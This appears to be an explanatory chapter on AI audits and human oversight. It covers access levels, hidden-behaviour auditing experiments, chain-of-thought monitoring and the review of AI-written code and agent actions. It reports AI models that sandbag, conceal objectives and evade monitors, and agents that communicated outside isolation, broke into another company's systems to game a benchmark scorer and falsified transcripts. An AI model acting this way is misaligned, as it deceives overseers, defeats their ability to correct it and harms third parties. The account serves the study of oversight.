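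Both remedies have drawbacks. Someone has to suspect that the career break affected the decision before testing for it, and a standard test that swaps only names and genders would miss it. Running dozens of variants for each rejected applicant could also take longer than reading the application from scratch. The test becomes practical when someone runs it once, on a large set of applications, for everyone who will use the system. That person needs to be able to query the model freely, which a recruiter reviewing rejections one at a time usually cannot do.

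## The access an auditor gets to a system

An auditor who can query the recruitment model freely can run the comparison that the recruiter could not, but may not know to test for career breaks. An auditor with access to the training data might notice that past recruiters rejected people with breaks, and an engineer might mention that a colleague spotted the problem last year.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how the result would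 shift if an input or weight changed slightly). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as source code, training data, documentation, internal test results and details of its use.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the system treats the inputs the auditor tries | Failures on inputs nobody tried, the cause of a failure |
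| Parameters and computations | Inputs that trigger rare failures, whether the model registers a fact such as an applicant's age | Whether the model acts on what it registers |
| Fine-tuning rights | Abilities that the developer suppressed without removing them | How often ordinary users would run into those abilities |
| Training data and documents | Likely sources of a fault, what the developer tested and knew | Whether the finished system behaves as described |
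| Logs and staff | What the system did in use, how the developer responded | Events nobody recorded, matters nobody mentions |

### What outputs alone leave open

A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use and finds no failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the system fails in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000. For a service that answers a million requests a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 failures daily. The bound also applies only to ordinary requests, so it does not rule out a backdoor, a failure that someone planted during training and that occurs only after a particular trigger.

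Casper and colleagues add that black-box access prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may give safe answers because the model produces them or because a filter blocks unsafe ones, and an auditor who sees only the final answers cannot tell which. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaws.

Gradients let an auditor calculate which change to an input pushes the model most strongly towards a failure, instead of guessing. This is useful even for a commercial model whose users never see its internals. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through calculations on an openly available model, then tried them on the commercial ones. Many inputs found this way look like gibberish, so an auditor who writes test questions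 by hand would be very unlikely to come across them.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor could train a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably is not adapting its answers to the user's politics. If it succeeds, that is weaker evidence that the model is adapting them. The recruitment model, for example, processes the whole CV, so its activations will almost certainly reflect a career break, whether or not the break affects the decision. To find out whether it does, the auditor would still need to compare applications with and without the break. A classifier may also find nothing because it is too crude, and Casper and colleagues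 acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains, and further training on a small number of examples can almost entirely undo the refusals. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model can use this to test what harmful knowledge it still has. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, or whose weights are public or might leak.

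Outside-the-box material helps auditors decide what to test. If a developer trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor can test for that group's biases. If the developer has already tested for one kind of failure, the auditor can spend time on others. Researchers have also examined widely used training datasets directly and found hateful and sexual content and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked.

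*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* is mostly an argument about which techniques each level of access permits, and it does not measure how much more auditors find with more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Querying a system gives concrete evidence of how that particular system would behave in practice, and the method works whatever the system's internal design. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* calls for the other levels in addition to queries. An auditor with all the documents but no way to run the system would have to take the developer's description on trust.

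### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that an auditor could leak the model or the methods behind it. A leak could hand trade secrets to competitors and put a dangerous model in the hands of people who would misuse it. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical: auditors run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers and never receive the weights. They could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one.
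- Physical: auditors work at the developer's offices in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear facilities in this way.
- Legal: auditors accept confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They also argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

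These replies show that a developer can give auditors access without handing over the model, but each one is incomplete. Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem. Some requests look harmless but are dangerous, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the model's parameters from certain combinations of weights and activations. They therefore suggest letting developers contest a request and have someone else decide. Having auditors work on site avoids much of this difficulty, but it is unclear whether a company could hold them to confidentiality as firmly as its own staff without outside legal rules.

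Besides protecting secrets, a company may refuse access because, as Casper and colleagues note, an audit could expose weak performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They quote Google, which claimed in 2021 while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat convincing as an argument against sharing source code, which reveals little about what a neural network has learned, but much less so as an argument against giving access to the network itself.

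### Models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can measure what auditors gain from their tools by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score in training by means its developers did not intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then audited the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. The result shows that human auditors can uncover what a model conceals. However, four teams are too few to show which tools or levels of access made the difference, and a team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer.

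In a similar exercise, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. Casper and colleagues would want fine-tuning rights in such cases, because it is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it is withholding an ability or lacks it.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They produced 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and gave each one of 14 behaviours. One model flattered its users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another presented code that only appeared to solve impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained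 all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder and a stronger method.

The agent ran on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model under audit. In each condition, the researchers gave it at most one other type of tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

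| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
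| Records of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box techniques in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. They do not need access to the model's weights, but they require more control than a chat window gives. An auditor limited to the public version of a product could not use them, even though that auditor also has "black-box access". An audit report therefore has to state exactly what the auditors could do, as Casper and colleagues also recommend.

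### Whether interpretability tools helped

Sheshadri and colleagues tested several interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal computations into something people can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens shows which words a model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to make the model more likely to behave in a certain way, such as honestly.

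The white-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training. On these, the agent succeeded in an average of 46.9% of runs with the tools and 40.2% without. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 models with the milder concealment training, which may partly explain why the gains did not carry over.

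In individual cases, some of the tools' output was useful and some was only suggestive. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government and led the agent to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so it could find the behaviour without access to the model's internals.

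The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming when the agent investigated the model that faked solutions to programming problems. Although this clue was accurate and close to the hidden behaviour, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not identify the trick. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this kind of failure, in which relevant evidence does not lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. Such output will impress someone who already knows what the model is hiding, so demonstrations by a tool's developers are weak evidence that the tool helps an auditor.

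Steering the models towards honesty misled the agent. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those false leads. Petri caused a milder form of the same problem. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri.

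All 56 models in *AuditBench* hide something, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor finds a hidden behaviour but not how often it raises a false alarm. An auditor that would report ten suspicions about a harmless model would do no worse in this test, but in practice it could keep a good system off the market or teach a developer to ignore audits. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave a small, readable trace inside a model. The investigator was a fairly small language model, and *AuditBench* did not test human auditors, who might use the same tools better or be misled by them in different ways.

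### Reasoning text as audit material

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can use this text much as a person uses scratch paper, building later steps on the ones already written. In contrast, it may write the explanations shown to reviewers after it has reached its answer. Writing down the steps is more useful to the model when the task is harder. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work.

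The text can still fail to match the computation behind the answer. A model performs a large calculation for every word it writes, and one of these calculations may be enough to make a simple decision. The recruitment model could reject a candidate this way without the career break ever appearing in the text. Training can also make the text less complete. If a developer penalises a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may stop writing about the shortcut but keep using it. Incriminating text is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than its absence is of a sound system.

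OpenAI researchers had already acknowledged this weakness in 2025, when, according to Gizmodo, several of them co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

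OpenAI qualified its findings. They came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors, and in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's finding about hard tasks. These points reduce the concern about what Astra will do unprompted, but they help an auditor less, because whether a clean record rules out misconduct depends on what the model can hide. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

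Changes in how developers build models could weaken this material further. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. They worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the design until people could not follow models' reasoning at all, rather than that Astra itself would be harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping the chain of thought readable.

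### An audit from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

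OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with the complete chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing needed to analyse the material, worth an estimated $400,000.

The choice of records affected what the investigators could conclude. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could not show how the attack fitted into the agents' other activity. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the shared message board. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They estimated from this check that agents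 in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

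The conclusions about motive depend heavily on the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can write little about its intentions. If these agents had done the same, the records would still have shown what they did, but their reasons would have been much less certain. The agents could also tamper with the records, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones that its search missed.

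Because nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an agent's change to a company's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the analysts lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

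The agreement with OpenAI also restricted the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had reported that agents used unauthorised message boards from May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with over a hundred in the private report, so outside readers can check less of the reasoning than OpenAI can.

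The investigators had logs and staff but could not query the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use, even by its own researchers. They therefore lacked the access that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as the minimum, and had to infer the effect of the impossible tasks from the records. With a working copy of the model, they could have run the same agents on solvable tasks to see whether the agents still looked for ways to cheat.

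In July, before the investigation, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work, The Decoder reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to take in "embedded evaluators". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator present during training could investigate how a behaviour arose, which METR could not do from one week's records. The companies still decide what the evaluators may see and publish.

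## How the type of system changes the overseer's task

METR's investigators had six days to make sense of what about 1,200 agents had done. The radiologist in the hospital case judges one marked scan at a time. Both oversee AI, but advice that helps one would be mostly useless to the other. Five properties of a system explain much of the difference:

- Error rate: how often the system is wrong, which can decide whether a reviewer helps at all, as the worked example on base rates showed.
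- Speed and volume: how much the system produces, and so how long the overseer has for each output.
- Steps without a person: how far the system gets before anyone looks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.
- Verifiability: how much effort it takes to find out whether an output is right. A wrong sum takes seconds to expose, while a wrong forecast that a borrower will repay may take years.
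- Relative skill: whether the system does the task better than the overseer would alone. If it does, the overseer's disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake.

| Type of system | Errors | Pace | Steps without a person | Checking | Who is better alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support for single cases | Vary with the kind of case | The professional's own | One | Takes judgment, and the truth may emerge late | Depends on the task |
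| Automation watched over time | Rare | Continuous, sometimes with seconds to react | Very many | Easy once something has visibly gone wrong | Usually the system in routine conditions, the person in odd ones |
| Text and code generators | Often in details | Faster than anyone can read | One, with a long output | Ranges from running a test to checking every sentence | Depends on the task |
| Agents | Add up over the steps | Fast, often several at once | Dozens or more | The result may not show how the agent got there | The system is faster, the person knows what they wanted |

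The types overlap. A coding assistant that suggests a function is a generator, and it becomes an agent once it also runs the code, reads the error message and tries again.

### Decision support, and who is better alone

Researchers have tested decision support far more than the other types. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 74 papers dating from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. About 85% of the resulting 370 comparisons came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options.

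Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, puts accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from decision tasks (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons this gain could be chance. The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant.

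Relative skill mattered more. When people were better alone, people and the AI system together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better alone, adding people made results worse on average (g = −0.54), so the people in these experiments failed the minimum test of useful oversight, which is whether the person and system together beat the system alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare experiments in which one research team used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Overturning about 9% of the system's verdicts at random would have lowered accuracy by the same amount. In classifying images of birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.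 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

Several things limit how far the average applies to a real workplace. Results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappears among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and criticises most of the experiments for not giving participants help with learning, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Studies that gave such help showed somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. A reviewer who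 hears back about earlier cases might therefore do better than the average suggests.

The problem has persisted as systems have improved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI system alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The confidence interval overlaps with the earlier one, so this is not clear evidence that the loss has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. In an analysis of causes that they treat as exploratory, results were better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task.

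*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians could consult the model as they liked, so the trial does not show what they would have done if they had been given its complete answer and told to check it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a later simulation in which physicians with an AI copilot did about as well as the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

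The pattern of a system's errors matters as well as their number. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations drawn on the images did not significantly reduce this effect. A consistent bias is hard to notice one case at a time, because each wrong answer resembles the last.

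### Automation watched over time

In most decision experiments, nothing happens until the person chooses, but an autonomous vehicle keeps driving while its overseer thinks. Gaube and colleagues count both time-critical and deliberative decisions as oversight, but when seconds matter, oversight often has to be a handover, in which the overseer has no time to study the situation.

Reliability makes oversight harder. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet needs help once in 100 hours of driving. A person who watches one vehicle waits 100 hours on average before it needs help, and will probably not be paying attention when it does. A person who watches 50 vehicles acts every two hours on average, which keeps them in practice, but they will probably be looking at another vehicle when one needs help. If the vehicles can stop safely and wait, most of the time pressure goes away, so building in that ability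 may improve oversight more than adding screens.

Gaube and colleagues also describe systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. Like an audit, it comes too late to protect current passengers, but it does not depend on anyone's reaction time.

### Generated code and the limits of review

The first difficulty in overseeing AI-generated text and code is their volume. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before the author merges it into the shared code.

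The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. The total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
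|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the volume grew so much, these shares don't show how the underlying counts changed. The number of changes on which a person wrote a comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving changes without comment.

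Two measures of quality changed little. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers merge, fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that revert an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, since a lot of visibly broken code would have forced developers to revert more changes.

Neither number measures how well people reviewed. A merge rate stays high if reviewers approve everything, so it cannot show that review still filters anything out. Reverts count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Developers can instead repair a faulty change with another change, and bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. They found that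 developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. Their measures would miss defects that surface later and code that is hard to maintain.

Even if quality did hold steady, human reviewers may never have caught many serious defects, automated reviewers may now catch them instead, or AI-written code may contain fewer of them. These explanations have very different implications for the value of human review. Separating them would take an experiment, such as planting known defects in code changes and counting how many reviewers find.

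*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half after early 2024. Reviewers also looked at AI-written pull requests less often than at others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

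*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those from humans, even though developers merged them faster on average. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. Merge speed is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny unless the size and difficulty of the change are also known.

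### Proofs that software can check

Developers cope with volume partly by running tests, which take little effort to run but cover only the situations somebody thought of. Mathematical proofs can be checked more rigorously. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Software checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such a formal proof could contain errors.

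A reviewer of an unformalised proof has to follow the whole argument, because one unjustified step can invalidate it and fluent mathematical prose can make that step hard to notice. If a specialist needed a week per manuscript, reviewing 722 of them would take almost 14 years. The reviewer must also know the field about as well as someone who could have found the proof.

With a formal proof, the reviewer can let software check the argument and focus on what it proves. They have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, that the definitions are the usual ones and that the proof assumes nothing extra. This also takes expertise, because a statement can be formally true and still differ from what a mathematician would understand by it. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, which can change the meaning of a statement that involves subtraction.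 But the reviewer reads only a few lines or pages of definitions, while checking the unformalised proof might mean reading a hundred pages of argument.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, people made results worse when the AI system was better than they were. But when software checks a proof, a mathematician who could never have found it can still oversee the model that wrote it, because checking the theorem's statement takes a different and smaller skill than finding the argument. The software does not judge whether a theorem is new or interesting, so people still have to.

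Few other outputs can be proved correct by software. A program can be checked against a formal specification, but someone must write the specification, and most software has none. Software can't prove that a decision to refuse a loan is correct, because there is no agreed formal statement of what would make it correct.

### How developers oversee agents

An agent's output includes everything it did along the way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Each interview lasted about an hour. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped what the developers described into four forms of work:

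- Control in advance: writing standing instructions, or a list of things the agent must never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings.
- Planning together: drafting a plan with the agent, cutting the task into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code oneself.
- Monitoring in real time: reading the agent's logs and reasoning as it works, and stopping it if necessary. The developers rarely did this.
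- Review afterwards: reading the changes, running tests and asking for corrections. They talked about this most.

Much of the work therefore came before the agent had produced anything. The developers planned carefully, partly to reduce later review, and small tasks also gave them less reason to watch the agent. Those who stepped in midway found it inefficient. One said that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

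Review was hard because the developers had not written the code. One said it took him a long time to make a tiny change, such as to a font size. After every correction they felt they had to read everything again, as the agent might have altered something else. Some still read each line, especially in large existing systems, but for prototypes they let agents run with little scrutiny. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

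| Shortcut | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accept code that passes the tests | The tests miss the fault, or the agent wrote weak tests |
| Skim the output, the stated reasons or a summary | Subtle errors, or a summary that doesn't match the work |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The developer knows least exactly where an error would be hardest to see |

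In a variant of the last shortcut, one developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair to the developers, but interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave agents fairly small tasks. These observations are early by 2026 standards, and skimming would be riskier on longer tasks.

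### Approving, skipping and interrupting

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and compared how they reviewed these requests with how they reviewed code. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Actions can do damage that never appears in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password.

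Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. The survey cannot show why, but people who use agents heavily may both encounter more incidents and approve more freely. The sample was not representative, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, largely because people had completed the questionnaire too fast.

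Usage data show similar habits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a careful person would also approve almost every command if almost all were harmless. The contrast with plans suggests more strongly that the form of a request affects how carefully people review it, though plans may simply need correction more often. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when changing course is easy, whereas permission requests arrive dozens of times in the middle of other work.

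According to Hyrax, a company blog that summarises a test by Anthropic, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which now decides on such requests in the default mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in smoother sessions, so an independent repetition of the test would be useful.

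These figures can be combined into a rough estimate. If people reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, their d′ is about 0.8, well below the 1.9 of the reviewer in the worked example. If all mistakes count equally, their review helps only when more than 18% of commands are dangerous. But missing a dangerous command may destroy a database, while a needless rejection wastes a few seconds. If a miss is a thousand times worse, the requests do more good than harm once about one command in 4,500 is dangerous, ignoring the time people spend on them. Such review can therefore be better than none, but it is still a weak safeguard because it lets through about 86% of dangerous commands.

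Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% after roughly 750 sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The same pattern could arise if cautious people stopped using the tool before they reached 750 sessions.

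In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but sent it a correction after about 46% of their prompts. Most intervention therefore came after the agent had finished a turn. A correction at that point can repair code, but it cannot restore a file that the agent has deleted without a backup. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem to have understood this. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, they called for bounded, observable or reversible agents in more than half of their answers. Limits and undo functions reduce the harm from missed errors, even when the overseer misses most of them.

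### Systems that are nearly always right

If a system makes one mistake in every 1,000 outputs, or ten in 10,000, the improved reviewer from the worked example, who rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones, would correct eight mistakes and introduce about 100. Spot checks would not help much either, because a random sample of 200 outputs would usually contain no mistakes.

A warning signal helps, but the gain can be small even with a good signal and a skilled reviewer. Suppose a low confidence score marks 200 of the 10,000 outputs, and five of the ten mistakes are among them. The original reviewer, who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, would correct three mistakes and introduce about ten. The improved reviewer would correct four and introduce two, leaving eight mistakes in the 10,000 outputs instead of ten.

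A person can still be useful to such a system in three situations. One is when a missed mistake does much more harm than a needless rejection. Without any signal, the improved reviewer does more good than harm if a missed mistake is more than about 12 times as bad, which is plausible for a wrong drug dose or an agent about to erase data.

Another is a task in which a reviewer can demonstrate a mistake. If an organisation lets reviewers overturn an output only when they can point to a specific fault, such as a source that contradicts it, they will reject far fewer correct outputs. Even if they then caught only 30% of mistakes, they would improve the results of a system that errs once in 1,000 outputs, as long as they rejected fewer than about 3 correct outputs in 10,000.

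The third is private knowledge. A radiologist may know that the patient had an operation last week, which the tool cannot register. In that case, the tool's better reading of the average scan hardly matters. The gain in the bird experiment, from 73% and 81% alone to 90% together, likewise required people and the system to make different mistakes. An overseer who learned everything from the system's display, or who has lost the skill to judge a case unaided, is unlikely to have this advantage.

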